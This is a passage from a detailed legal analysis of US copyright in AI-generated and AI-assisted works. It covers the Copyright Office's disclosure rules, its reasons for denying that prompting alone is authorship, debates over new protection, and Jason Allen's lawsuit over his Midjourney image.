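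When a party alleges that an applicant knowingly gave inaccurate information, the court must ask the Register of Copyrights what she would have done had she known, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Filings Under Section 411* explains. In January 2026, for example, a federal court in Massachusetts asked about the registration of a twenty-page builder's brochure. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Response of the Register of Copyrights to Request* (2026) gives her answer.

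In *Unicolors v. H&M* (2022), the Supreme Court interpreted the knowledge requirement to mean that the applicant must have been "actually aware of, or willfully blind to" the inaccuracy. Kasunic said in the U.S. Copyright Office webinar that this standard excuses mistakes of law as well as of fact. So an illustrator who did not know that she had to disclose AI-generated pictures can keep her certificate and sue, unless she deliberately avoided finding out.

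Kasunic thought a court was unlikely to find a knowing inaccuracy in an application filed before the guidance. Even for later applications, a court has to decide what each applicant knew. Courts will presumably find claims of ignorance harder to believe as the rule becomes better known, especially from a publisher with its own lawyers.

The right outcome is less clear for an artist who has read the guidance and thinks it is wrong. Suppose she believes her prompts make her the author, so she claims the whole image and does not mention AI. She does not think her claim of authorship is false, and the D.C. Circuit in *Thaler* left open how much human direction is enough. But she knows the Office wants her to disclose the AI-generated material and chooses not to. A court could reasonably decide either way. She would be safer if she disclosed the AI system and argued with the Office about authorship,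 although the Office would probably refuse a claim to the whole image.

The other condition in section 411(b) is that the Register would have refused the claim had she known the facts. She would have refused a claim to a picture made entirely by an AI system. The answer is less certain for Caitlyn's book, because the Office would have registered the text. But it would not have registered a claim to the entire book if it had known about the pictures, and it refused Allen's application because he would not narrow his claim.

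In *Oliver v. Meow Wolf* (2023), the nearest precedent the U.S. Copyright Office cites, a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created. The case did not involve AI, but if a court applied the same reasoning to an author who knowingly claimed AI-generated pictures, she could lose the registration for the text she wrote. She would have to register the text again before suing, and it would probably be too late to recover statutory damages or attorney's fees for any infringement that had already begun.

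No widely reported infringement suit from 2025 or 2026 seems to have depended on undisclosed AI use, so this part of the system is largely untested. The U.S. Copyright Office lists six replies to courts under section 411(b) between January 2025 and April 2026, but only by case name, so the list does not show whether any involved AI. Allen and Sahni sued to challenge the Office's refusals, and neither has a registration that a defendant could attack.

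A registration that survives a challenge under section 411(b) still does not protect AI-generated material. Kasunic warned that an owner cannot base an infringement claim on undisclosed AI-generated material merely because her certificate is valid. That follows if the Office is right about authorship. But a defendant may first have to overcome the certificate's presumption of validity, and a defendant who doesn't think to ask how the work was made may well settle.

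### The cost of candor

Thaler's lawyer had told the Office that its rule encourages people to lie, and Alex Garens, who represented Sahni before the Office, made a similar criticism in 2023. Managing IP's *US Copyright Office refuses AI-assisted ‘derivative’ work* quotes him as warning that, if creators lose protection by using AI-powered tools, they will either give up the tools or keep using them without telling the Office. In his view, such concealment would undermine "the integrity of the entire registration system". Garens was objecting mainly to the Office's view that Sahni had not authored the restyled image, but anyone with AI-generated material to disclaim has the same incentive to hide it.

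Unless someone investigates, an illustrator who conceals the AI-generated material in a picture gets a more useful certificate than one who honestly disclaims it. The disclaimer shows competitors which parts the illustrator does not claim, while a certificate without one supports a claim to the whole picture.

The U.S. Copyright Office says the disclosure requirement is not burdensome. Applicants need only provide a "brief statement" and don't have to list their tools or work out how much of the work each one produced. A disclaimer also reduces the chance that a defendant can later challenge the registration under section 411(b). The Office responds to the charge that it penalises people for using AI by saying that it treats a public-domain novel in a new illustrated edition the same way.

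This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the form takes too much effort. It doesn't really answer Garens, whose concern was that applicants give up a claim to part of the work.

The Office could reply that an honest applicant loses no rights she had by disclosing her use of AI. If an AI system determined how the pictures look, they had no copyright before she applied, and a competitor who hides the same use has only a presumption of validity that the evidence would defeat. I think that reasoning holds if the Office is right about who authored the pictures, which applicants like Allen deny. It also does little to deter people from staying silent when nobody is likely to examine their work. Silence is riskiest for the owner of a valuable work, because she is most likely to sue and to face a defendant who can afford to investigate how she made it.

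## Why the Office does not treat prompting as authorship

The Office does not regard an applicant as the author of a picture if she only wrote the prompt for it. It explained why in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025), a report that followed a public inquiry.

### The inquiry and the report

Before it opened the inquiry, the Office had already issued its 2023 guidance, which compared a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. *The Copyright Office and the First Two AI Reports* (Townsend Gard and Mgbojikwe, 2025) quotes the Office's example of a user who asks for a poem about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare. The user can expect a recognisable poem that mentions copyright and sounds a bit like Shakespeare, but the system determines the rhymes, the structure and the words in each line.

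In August 2023 the Office asked the public, among other things, whether a person could control an AI system closely enough to be the author of its output, for example by choosing the training material or revising a prompt many times. It received more than 10,000 comments, from all fifty states and 67 countries. About half dealt with copyright in AI output. According to the Office, the "vast majority" of commenters thought that existing law was adequate and that copyright does not cover material generated wholly by AI. They disagreed about output to which a person had contributed something.

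The Office concluded in January 2025 that courts can decide case by case, under existing law, whether copyright protects works made with AI. When a work combines human and AI-generated material, copyright can cover an author's own drawing that remains visible in the output, or her creative edits and arrangement. It does not cover material if no person had enough control over its expression. The Office found that prompts alone do not give the user enough control, "based on the functioning of current generally available technology".

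Neither the report nor the Office's earlier guidance binds judges. In November 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described the copyright status of AI-generated works as unsettled. The Office expected courts to say more about human authorship, partly by reviewing its refusals to register works.

### Assisting an author or standing in for one

Many commenters worried that a rule about AI would cover software they had used for years, some of which now includes AI. Film studios use such software to make actors look younger or remove crowds from a scene, musicians use it to identify chord progressions, and programmers use it to look for errors in code. In response, the U.S. Copyright Office distinguished AI that assists a person from AI that acts as "a stand-in for human creativity". Assistance that enhances what a person has expressed does not affect copyright. If the system "makes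 expressive choices", the Office has to examine what the person contributed.

Whether an AI system assists a writer or stands in for one depends on how the writer uses it, so the same software can do either. The novelist in the Office's webinar asked for dialogue but used none of it, so the system was only an assistant. If the novelist had put the dialogue in the book, the system would have stood in for the writer. One company, Scenario, wanted the Office to presume that copyright covers the output of platforms that handle several media but not of those that handle only one, whereas the Office preferred to look at each use.

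The Office's clearest example of AI assistance is a recording by Randy Travis, a country singer who has had limited speech since a stroke. Another singer, James Dupré, performed the song "Where That Came From". An AI model developed from Travis's earlier vocal tracks then converted the performance into Travis's voice while keeping Dupré's phrasing, articulation and dynamics. The Office registered the recording because the team had used AI as a tool rather than to generate expression. A user who asks a music generator for a sad country song contributes no comparable performance for the system to convert.

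Other cases are harder to classify. The law firm Perkins Coie objected that the Office did not explain why users have any more control over a tool that fills the space left by an unwanted object, or predicts how someone will look in old age, than over a prompted image generator. The firm also said the Office did not explain why such a tool's choices are less "expressive" than the generator's.

This is a fair criticism. The Office could apply its de minimis rule to a small patch of background, but an aged face may be the most noticeable thing in a shot. The better defence is that a person filmed the actor and the scene, so the film has a human author whatever happens to the face. That argument supports copyright in the film as a whole but leaves open whether anyone authored the wrinkles. The labels "assist" and "stand in" don't help with that question, because an examiner can't choose between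 them until she knows who determined the expression.

### From a prompt to a picture

The U.S. Copyright Office's argument about prompts starts from the rule that copyright never protects ideas. The Office regards a prompt as an instruction to the system that conveys "unprotectible ideas". The wording of a prompt may have its own copyright if it is creative enough, but this does not extend to the picture the system produces. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025), a paper that opposes copyright in AI output, describes any copyright in a series of prompts as probably "thin". Someone who copied only the picture might not infringe the copyright in the prompts.

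The Office also argues that the AI system determines how a user's idea looks. To illustrate, it gave Google's Gemini a prompt for a "bespectacled cat in a robe reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe". The prompt also specified foggy, stormy weather, cinematic lighting, highly detailed wood and a medium shot with the subject in the centre.

Gemini produced a cat with spectacles and a pipe but left out the detailed wood that the prompt requested. The prompt did not specify the cat's breed, colouring, size, pose or facial expression, or what it wore under the robe, so Gemini filled in these details. It also added a human hand holding the newspaper, which was not in the prompt. The Office concluded that users do not control how their ideas become "fixed expression", the step that makes someone an author under *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*.

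The Office relied on court cases between people who commission works and people who make them. It reads the D.C. Circuit's 1988 opinion in the *Reid* litigation as treating even detailed suggestions to a sculptor as only ideas. In *Geshwind v. Garrick* (1990), a federal court in New York held that a producer who had requested some changes to an animated clip and suggested others was not its author, because he had not materially constrained how the animator carried out his instructions. *Andrien* is the exception, because the printer who carried out the instructions did only "rote or mechanical" work. The Office thinks an AI user is further from that exception than an ordinary client, who can at least oversee and understand what a human artist is doing.

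Some systems also rewrite the user's prompt before they use it. ChatGPT, for instance, wrote its own detailed prompts for OpenAI's image model DALL·E 3. The Office considers this further evidence that the user lacks control over the result.

The Office also cites the fact that one prompt can produce many different outputs. When it ran the cat prompt again, it got "a much different image" of a cat in a stormy setting. Udio, a music generator, tells its users that the same text describes an infinite number of possible tracks. The Kernochan Center for Law, Media and the Arts warned that a copyright in a prompt that covered all its possible outputs would come uncomfortably close to a copyright in a method of making images, which section 102(b) of the Copyright Act does not allow.

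Variation between outputs matters less than the Office's presentation suggests. Midjourney, another image generator, lets users fix the "seed", the number that starts the generation process, and get nearly the same image each time they repeat a prompt. A user who does this can reproduce her cat, but she still has not decided what its face looks like. Her authorship is doubtful because the prompt left so much undecided, and that would be true even if the system always produced the same cat.

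The Office does not treat a user as an author for revising a prompt again and again. The user may work for days, but *Feist* held that effort alone, the "sweat of the brow", earns no copyright. According to the Office, a revised prompt works the same way as the original, so the user is "re-rolling" the dice to get more outputs to choose from, and in the end accepts the system's interpretation of her words. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, compared the process to spinning a roulette wheel until it lands on something the user likes.

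The dice comparison goes too far. Each throw of a die has the same odds, but a user who adds "grey Persian" to the cat prompt will probably get more grey Persians, so revising the prompt does give her some influence. The Office argues more convincingly that she has only made her idea more specific, and that someone or something else still has to draw the cat.

### Adopting an output

Some commenters argued that a user becomes the author when she recognises the image she wanted and stops prompting. This theory, usually called "authorship by adoption", goes back to *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engravings of old paintings. The Second Circuit said that if a copyist's bad eyesight, or surprise at a clap of thunder, made his version differ from the original, he could adopt the accidental variation "as his and copyright it".

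Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo, two scholars whom the U.S. Copyright Office cites, replied that adopting an output cannot replace helping to make the work. If it could, people would effectively get rights in ideas. Daniel Gervais, a law professor, gave the example of someone who wants a picture of an elephant at sunset with trees in the distance and finds one in a gallery that specialises in the African savanna. The picture matches his idea, but he is not its author. The Illusion of More's *USCO Issues 2nd Report on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary sympathetic to the Office, likewise compares accepting an output to claiming copyright in a work one has found.

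The Office agreed that adoption alone is not enough for authorship, and accepted the Kernochan Center's view that choosing a single output is not a creative act. *Alfred Bell* is compatible with this, because the engraver had made the engraving and adopted only an accident within it. Gervais's example is less conclusive, because the elephant picture was hanging in the gallery before the visitor thought of it, whereas the cat picture did not exist until someone at the Office wrote the prompt. The prompter is therefore a cause of the picture, unlike the gallery visitor, but a client who commissions a painting is also a cause of it.

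### Chance, detail and degree

Human artists also rely on chance. Commenters mentioned Jackson Pollock, who could not control exactly where his paint would land, and nature photographers who set up a stationary camera and wait for an animal to enter the frame. Copyright can protect both kinds of work. The Office answered that Pollock chose the colours, number of layers, texture and placement of each addition, and used his own body to carry out those choices. The photographer chose the camera's angle, location, speed and exposure. The Office considers "the degree of human control, rather than the predictability of the outcome".

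The answer is convincing about Pollock but less so about the photographer, who leaves the animal's pose to chance and uses a machine to make the picture. A prompter who asks for a medium shot with the subject in the centre seems to make the same sort of choice as the photographer. But a camera always applies its settings, whereas Gemini left out the wood the prompt requested. If an image system followed such requests reliably, the Office would find it much harder to distinguish its users from the photographer.

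Other critics argued that a long prompt can contain expression as well as ideas. Law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Jon Sprigman and Matthew Sag thought someone should count as the author if her instructions were so detailed that the output reflected her "original conception of the work". Commenter Christa Laser wrote that users can control lighting, pose, style, facial expressions and setting. The Authors Guild, one of the sceptics, accepted that a prompt could be directive enough to count as authorship, but thought this would be rare.

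The Office did not deny that a detailed prompt might contain "the user's desired expressive elements", but replied that, at present, such a prompt does not control how the system processes them. This makes the dispute partly factual, and it is hard to reconcile with the Office's statement that prompts essentially convey ideas. The better reason to doubt that long prompts amount to authorship is the change of medium from words to images. A 500-word description of a face still fits many different faces, and whoever draws one has to choose among them. The Kernochan Center did not rule out authorship in such cases, but it thought the description would need "an extremely high degree of precision".

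The remaining objection is that control is a matter of degree and *Feist* requires very little creativity. The Evangelical Christian Publishers Association compared a user who keeps revising prompts to a painter who keeps dabbing at a canvas until it matches her vision. The Congressional Research Service notes that some commentators think the Copyright Act does not require such exacting control.

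Some authorities abroad give repeated prompting more weight. Japan's 2024 guidelines list the number of attempts as one factor in deciding whether copyright covers an output, along with the content of the prompts, the user's selection and any later corrections. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court held that a man who had used more than 150 prompts and made further adjustments was the author of an image he generated with Stable Diffusion. According to *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, a court in Hangzhou reached a similar result in 2024 for a user who had written over 30 prompts and edited the image in Photoshop. Both courts relied on more than the number of prompts, and their decisions do not affect American law, but they show that courts can require human authorship without excluding iterative prompting.

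The Office accepts that control comes in degrees but sets a very high threshold for prompts. It suggests that a prompter would qualify as an author if the system's contribution became "rote or mechanical", as in *Andrien*. Yet the joint authorship cases it cites require less. Under *Brownstein v. Lindsay* (2014), a co-author must supply "some non-trivial amount" of expression but need not control everything else. A prompter could therefore claim the parts of the picture that her words determined, even if she did not author the cat's face. The Office would presumably answer that spectacles, a pipe and a newspaper are ideas until someone draws them. That is probably right for a short prompt, but less clearly so for several pages specifying the exact position of every object.

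The Office's wording also varies. It writes in its list of conclusions that prompts alone "do not" provide sufficient control, but on the report's last page of analysis that they are "unlikely" to do so. The milder wording fits better with the Office's promise to judge each work on its facts. An applicant with an unusually precise prompt could reasonably rely on that wording, but should still expect a refusal.

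### Image systems that edit on instruction

The Office based its January 2025 conclusion on the systems available then, and its own test was one prompt run twice. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), a large study published two months later, provides better evidence. It asked people to reproduce a goal image by steering an image model, and human raters found the attempts unsatisfactory 60 percent of the time. After five tries, the last image was closer to the goal than the first only 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Professional prompt engineers also steered the models poorly.

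These results broadly support the Office. Revising a prompt helped a little, so it was not quite like throwing dice, but most users were far from controlling the result. However, five tries is not many, and someone who works for weeks might do better. The study also measured how well people could reach a goal by prompting, whereas many newer image systems let a user keep a picture and ask in ordinary words for one change. She could tell such a system to replace the cat's human hand with a paw and leave the rest alone. If it does, her earlier decisions remain in the picture and the next instruction builds on them, which would not happen with a new throw of the dice.

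The U.S. Copyright Office had already treated some editing tools more favourably than prompts. Midjourney lets users mark part of an image and regenerate only that part with a new prompt. The Office wrote that tools like this can let the user control "the selection and placement of individual creative elements", so the output may qualify for copyright if the changes are original enough. In a footnote, it also cited ChatGPT's "canvas", where users can write instructions for particular edits to a document or code.

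It is hard to see why circling the cat's hand with a cursor should count for more than typing "the hand holding the newspaper". The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) welcomed the Office's position on editing but disagreed that selecting, editing and adapting can be separated from iterative prompting. Ladhani (2026) is more cautious in *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. She thinks an artist who erases and adjusts parts of an AI-generated image by hand has a good claim, but one who only tells the system to make the changes would probably fail.

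The commission cases support Ladhani. A portrait painter who makes twenty corrections at a client's request is still the author. By that reasoning, an AI system that follows instructions well is like a better commissioned artist, and the user is still only the client. But in those cases the court was usually choosing between two people, one of whom had clearly made the work, whereas if the AI user is not the author, nobody is. The Office sees nothing wrong with that result, and *Kelley*, the wildflower garden case, shows that a court can reach it even when a person planned the work. Still, a judge may be less willing to apply the commission cases strictly when ruling for the user would not deprive a human artist of authorship.

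So the newer systems weaken the Office's factual claim that revising a prompt does not alter the user's control, but its legal claim that asking for a feature is different from expressing it remains. How much they weaken the factual claim depends on how faithfully they make small changes without altering anything else, which the 2025 study did not measure.

The Office wrote that prompts might one day control expression well enough to "reflect human authorship", and that further advances could call for a different conclusion. It also pointed out that users may have less control as systems get better at rewriting prompts automatically. Some uncertainty about how a prompt will affect the output may be inherent in models with billions of parameters.

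The Office says that what matters is how someone uses a system, not the system's inherent characteristics. But Ladhani points out that it could not have reached a conclusion about "current generally available technology" without examining what that technology can do. She is right, so the Office's conclusion about prompts can go out of date as the technology changes. A decision in Allen's case may not settle the matter for newer systems, because it concerns an image the Office first refused in December 2022.

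### Whether Congress should create new protection

The Office also considered whether Congress should protect AI output that existing law leaves out, either by amending the Copyright Act or by creating a special (*sui generis*) right outside copyright. Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer, was among the commenters who wanted protection. He repeated the economic argument he had made for Thaler and suggested a legal presumption that the owner of an AI system is the author of its output. A National Law Review article describes a more democratic version of the argument, in which protection would encourage people who are not professional artists to express themselves and perhaps earn money from it.

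Opponents, including Google, answered that a machine needs no incentive. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, wrote that hope of copyright in outputs drives "very little to no innovation in generative AI". Developers can already rely on patents, trade secrets, copyright in their software and the advantage of being first. Xiyin Tang and other commenters added that AI output costs so little to make that its producers can compete with imitators without legal protection.

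The U.S. Copyright Office agreed that the need for new incentives was unclear, since AI had developed and spread quickly without them. It also wrote that more protection would undermine the goals of copyright if a large volume of AI-generated works crowded out human-authored ones. Universal Music Group, a record company, had reported an estimated 170 million AI-generated tracks that threatened to dilute musicians' royalties. The Office feared that authors would produce fewer works if they could not make a living.

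The argument about machines is persuasive for a picture like Thaler's, but weaker for someone who spends a month prompting, because she is human and may well respond to incentives. Tang's point about cost answers part of this, but a month of prompting still takes effort. The evidence about the flood of AI output is also limited. Universal's figure comes from a company with a stake in the outcome, and people released the tracks without any assurance of copyright. The figure shows that AI output can threaten royalties, but it doesn't show how much more people would produce if Congress protected it. Even so, the advocates of new protection had to show that it would do some good, which is difficult because the industry has grown rapidly without it.

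Supporters of a special right thought Congress could give it a shorter term than copyright and set rules for who would own it. Congress has created similar rights for semiconductor chip designs and boat hulls. Most commenters who addressed the idea opposed it because they expected the same harm to human authors, and the Consumer Technology Association warned that such rights can quickly become obsolete. The Office accepted that Congress could consider such a right, but thought that experience with chips and hulls was too limited to reveal much about AI.

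Commenters gave three further reasons for changing the law:

- **Disability.** Some argued that protection would help people who cannot hold a paintbrush or who have difficulty writing. The Office replied that the uses they described were assistive, so existing law already covers the results, as it did for Travis's recording.
- **Foreign competition.** One commenter predicted that creative industries would move to countries with friendlier rules. The Office found no clear gap between countries yet and said the United States should not abandon its principles because others might not share them.
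- **Certainty.** Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub warned that doubts about protection reduce the commercial value of works made with AI tools. The Office answered that a statute could not draw much brighter lines, because each case depends on how someone made the work.

The reply about certainty is the least satisfactory. Congress could not decide every case in advance, but it could say whether prompts alone can ever be enough for authorship, or adopt a list of factors like Japan's. The Office preferred to leave this to the courts. That avoids tying a rule to technology that may soon change, but it leaves applicants waiting for a judgment. In its November 2026 survey, the Congressional Research Service still listed a law on copyright in AI-generated works as something Congress might consider, but the bills and proposals it named all concerned training AI systems on copyrighted works.

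## The dispute over Théâtre D'opéra Spatial

A federal court in Colorado may give applicants their first judgment on prompting. Jason Allen, an artist, sued the Office there in September 2024 because it would not register "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial", a picture he had made with Midjourney. Unlike Thaler, who had named a machine as the author of his picture, Allen named himself. Allen's picture was already well known when he applied, because it had won the digital art prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. *A 'Slippery Business'* (Battat, 2026) describes it as the first AI-generated image to win there.

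### How Allen made the picture

*Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* (2025) summarises Allen's complaint, in which he says he prompted Midjourney for women in Victorian dresses performing opera. He says he also asked for a space helmet on each performer, a stage, an audience and a window onto the world outside.

Allen told the Office that he had entered prompts "at least 624 times". Each time, Midjourney produced a grid of four images. According to the complaint, he looked at which instructions had worked, then rephrased, added or deleted some and tried again. He says this taught him how Midjourney responded to his words and led him to develop a "writing technique" for prompts.

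Allen then chose one image and used Midjourney's "variations" feature, which generates four more with a similar style and composition. He accepted one of the four (the Midjourney image). He enlarged it with Midjourney's upscaler, edited it in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI. He described the Photoshop work as adjusting "cosmetic details/flaws/artifacts", though Battat says Allen also created some new visual content. The U.S. Copyright Office calls the changes modest. It printed the two versions side by side in its January 2026 brief and described their subjects, poses, composition and lighting as nearly identical.

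### From the application to the Review Board

Allen applied on September 21, 2022, naming himself as the only author and not mentioning AI. The examiner, who knew from press coverage that he had used Midjourney, asked whether it had been "a mere assisting instrument" or had conceived and executed the picture, which was essentially Kaminstein's question from 1965. The examiner also asked for the exact prompts.

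Allen refused to disclose his prompts. He listed the kinds of things they covered, such as the overall subject, type of scene, tone, colours, composition, style or era, and how lifelike the picture should be. He also said he had adjusted some of Midjourney's settings, but not which ones. Reed Smith's *How to navigate the distinction between AI-generated material and AI-assistive use* gives confidentiality as his reason. In his first request for reconsideration, he compared disclosure to "explaining a magic trick", because a trick seems far less impressive once people know how it works.

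This decision hurt Allen's case. He argues that his prompts controlled the picture, but the record that a judge can consider doesn't contain them.

The examiner next asked for the Midjourney image and compared it with the finished picture. The examiner decided that Allen had "added new creative authorship" and offered to consider registering it if he limited his claim to his own work. Allen declined, and the Office refused the application.

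In its 2026 brief, the U.S. Copyright Office says that Allen "likely could have" registered the picture with a disclaimer, but later on the same page says it "would have issued a certificate". The Review Board had been more guarded, writing that Allen could file a new application and explain why his changes amounted to authorship. So Allen turned down a good but uncertain chance of a narrow registration, which would have left out nearly everything that someone copying the picture would want.

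Allen asked for reconsideration in January 2023, and the Office refused again that June. In his second request, on July 12, he made four arguments:

- Writing a series of prompts takes as much creativity as other kinds of art.
- The Midjourney image was only "raw material", which he had transformed.
- The Office was making a value judgment about artists' tools.
- Artists would find it a burden to list every tool and how much it had contributed.

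The Board rejected all four on September 5, 2023.

### Two reasons for the refusal

The Board found that Allen was not the author of the Midjourney image, and that he would not exclude it from his claim.

On authorship, the Board found that Allen's only contribution to the Midjourney image was the text he typed. In the Board's understanding, Midjourney "does not treat text prompts as direct instructions". Its training data and the random visual noise from which it starts mostly determine what the picture looks like. Allen offered his 624 attempts as proof of control, but the Board took them as a sign that he lacked it, because users may need hundreds of tries to get an image they like.

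On the disclaimer, the Board found that the Midjourney image "remains in substantial form in the final Work" and was plainly more than de minimis, although it said that later cases might be less clear. The Board did not decide whether the Photoshop edits were creative enough to register, and it did not consider the Gigapixel enlargement.

If Allen authored the Midjourney image, he had nothing to disclaim. But the disclaimer requirement also makes his case harder, because he claimed the whole picture. In his motion, he says that "at least some" of the picture reflects his creative decisions. That might give him a copyright in part of it, but it would not make the refusal wrong if more than a trivial amount of the picture was not his work.

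To win on the application he filed, Allen must show either that he authored nearly all of the Midjourney image or that the U.S. Copyright Office could not demand a disclaimer. The disclaimer is probably the weakest part of his case. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler* identifies five main arguments in his motion, and none is about the disclaimer. The Office says the motion mentions it only once, and has asked the judge to treat this as a concession.

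### The lawsuit so far

Allen filed *Allen v. Perlmutter* on September 26, 2024, under the Administrative Procedure Act, and the case went to Judge William J. Martínez. Allen claimed that the refusal had "crushed" his ability to make money from the picture because so many people were copying it. In April 2025, according to Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter*, his lawyer asked to leave the case because Allen had not paid all his bills. The judge refused, and within days Allen had hired Ryan Abbott, Thaler's lawyer.

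Abbott had argued for Thaler that a work needs no human author. Allen's lawyers still say, in a footnote to his motion, that the Act contains no human authorship requirement. But Allen does not need that argument, because his main claim is that the picture "has a clear human author".

Allen moved for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, on August 25, 2025. Edward Lee, a law professor, filed an amicus brief (a brief from a non-party) supporting him on September 3. The judge paused the case in October during a government shutdown. The Office responded on January 16, 2026, with its own motion for summary judgment. Allen filed a combined reply and opposition to that motion on February 27, according to the Artificial Inventor Project, which publishes the filings.

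That completed the briefing. Judge Martínez had not ruled by May 28, 2026, when Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026) described the case as pending.

### How much creativity, and whose

In his motion, Allen starts from *Feist* and argues that copyright requires only originality and fixation. He says nobody disputes fixation, so the Office must have found his picture unoriginal. But *Feist* describes the required level of creativity as "extremely low". According to IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025), Allen answers any suggestion that the picture is "garden variety" by saying that it "literally won a state art competition".

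The Office answers that it never found that the picture lacked sufficient creativity. This is a good answer because *Feist* requires independent creation by the author as well as creativity, and a prize jury can confirm that a picture is striking but not who determined how it looks.

Allen relies most on *Burrow-Giles Lithographic Co. v. Sarony*, an 1884 photography case. In his reading, the Supreme Court looked for the photographer's creative choices and did not count the use of a camera against him. In his complaint, Allen compares himself to a film director working with a cameraman. He also cites a law review article's claim that Sarony's assistants staged the scene and operated the camera.

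The Office agrees that an author may use a machine and need not make the work by hand. But it argues that Sarony's choices appeared in the photograph. He had posed Oscar Wilde, selected the costume and draperies, and arranged the light. In the Office's view, nothing in Allen's description of his prompts is equivalent to those choices. The Office dismisses the point about assistants because the Court did not consider their part in the photograph. It is right about the precedent, since the Court accepted a finding that Sarony had made the arrangements himself.

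Allen's request for Victorian dresses and space helmets somewhat resembles Sarony's choice of costume, but Sarony photographed actual clothes, whereas Midjourney had to design the dresses. The *Sarony* decision therefore helps Allen only against the claim that using a machine rules out authorship, and the Office doesn't make that claim.

The U.S. Copyright Office also points out that Allen did not claim, in his description to the examiner, to have specified the number of people, the types or colours of particular dresses, or the background. His complaint is more specific. If some of those details appear only in the complaint, the judge should ignore them, just as the judge in Thaler's case rejected facts that Thaler raised too late.

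### Prompts as instructions

The Office relies on two of the commission cases, *S.O.S., Inc. v. Payday, Inc.* and *M.G.B. Homes, Inc. v. Ameron Homes, Inc.*, to argue that Allen supplied only ideas. In *S.O.S.*, the Ninth Circuit held that someone who "merely describes" what a commissioned work should do or look like is not a joint author, even though the woman in that case had told the programmers how the software should sort data. The Office also quotes Allen's statement in his own motion that he "refined this idea over 600 times".

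A slip of wording is weak evidence, but the two cases are difficult for Allen because his list of what the prompts covered reads like a client's brief to an illustrator. His best response is that, unlike with the clients in those cases, no other person is competing with him for authorship. Neither decision binds a court in Colorado, which is in the Tenth Circuit.

*Meshwerks, Inc. v. Toyota Motor Sales U.S.A., Inc.* (2008) does bind it. The Tenth Circuit denied copyright to digital models of Toyota cars because they only copied the cars' shapes. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on that court, wrote that copyright covers a photograph to the extent it reflects the photographer's choices, such as pose, background and lighting. He also wrote that judges assessing originality look "only at the final product, not the process".

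Allen cites *Meshwerks* to show that a machine's involvement doesn't change the test for authorship. The Office cites its sentence about the final product to show that the effort of writing 624 prompts does not itself support a copyright claim. But that sentence also creates a difficulty for the Office, because the Board refused the application after examining the process, under the heading of the "circumstances of the Work's creation". Nobody could have told from the picture alone that Allen had used Midjourney. The Office can answer that Gorsuch was writing about originality, and that a court cannot decide who made something without asking how it was made. That seems right, but it means *Meshwerks* supports the Office on effort and gives little help in deciding who authored this picture, which nobody claims is a copy.

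### What Midjourney told its users

The Office's evidence about control comes largely from Midjourney's instructions. Midjourney advised users to concentrate on "the main concepts", write short, simple sentences and avoid long lists. It warned that the system does not understand grammar or sentence structure as people do, and that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. It also said that anything a user left out "will be randomized".

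The Office also cites examples in the record. A prompt for a "celadon owl pitcher" produced twelve green owl-shaped pitchers that differed in shape, shade and eye colour. Another prompt was for a happy white bunny with low ears. Several of the bunnies had high ears, one was missing an ear, and at least one looked unhappy.

This evidence shows what Midjourney did with short prompts from ordinary users. It is much weaker evidence of what someone could do after studying the system through hundreds of attempts. But Allen withheld the prompts that could have shown a closer match between his words and the picture, so the Office had little other evidence to consider.

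The Office overstates one point when it says in a footnote that at each stage Allen could only accept the whole image or reject it and try again. Its own account of the facts includes the variations feature, which he used to request four more images that kept the general style and composition of one he already had. That gave him a little more control than starting over, although he still could not choose what would change.

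*Jason Allen hires Ryan Abbott in case v. Copyright Office* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025) argues that the Office undermined its analysis of Allen's picture when it accepted, in its 2025 report, that regenerating selected parts of an image can amount to authorship. The argument has some force against the general rule on prompts, but it helps Allen less, because the process he described to the Office did not include selecting parts of the image and prompting Midjourney to change them.

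### Chance and adoption

Allen accuses the Office of a double standard. Photographers get copyright even when they capture a picture by luck, and he says courts have never denied it to them for lacking "sufficient control". He cites *Harney v. Sony Pictures Television, Inc.* (2013), about a photograph of a father carrying his daughter piggyback, to argue that timing a photograph is a creative choice even though it involves chance.

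The Office replies that randomness does not itself bar registration, but that it matters here because it shows how much of the picture came from Midjourney. The Office adds that the First Circuit did not base its decision in *Harney* on timing. The court held that the photographer's copyright did not cover the piggyback pose, the clothing, or the church against a bright blue sky.

*Harney* supports the Office on what copyright protects, but it also raises a possible double standard in the application form. Allen had to disclaim what Midjourney added, while photographers do not normally have to disclaim the sky. The Office does not require applicants to disclaim facts, ideas or other obvious material. Anyone can see that a photographer did not create the sky, but nobody could tell from Allen's picture or his application that Midjourney had generated most of the image. That distinction is reasonable,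 and it answers the charge of a double standard better than the Office's general remarks about control.

Allen also relies on the passage in *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* about an engraver who adopts an accidental variation as his own. He concludes that an author can adopt results "entirely out of his control". The Office notes that a later court called the passage dictum, and that the passage concerned accidents in the engraver's own work. The Office compares Allen to the builder in *M.G.B. Homes*, who approved someone else's drawings, and to the gardener in *Kelley*.

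Allen concedes in a footnote that choosing a shell on the beach may not make someone its owner. He can answer that the Midjourney image, unlike the shell, would not exist without him, but then the question is again whether his prompts expressed anything. Adoption therefore adds little to his case.

### Lee's brief and the "traditional elements of authorship"

Allen and Lee both attack the Office's test, under which it asks who conceived and executed the "traditional elements of authorship", a phrase from Register Kaminstein in 1965. Allen says the Office turned the Register's "musings" into a legal requirement that the Copyright Act does not contain. He also argues that the Act does not limit the tools an author may use.

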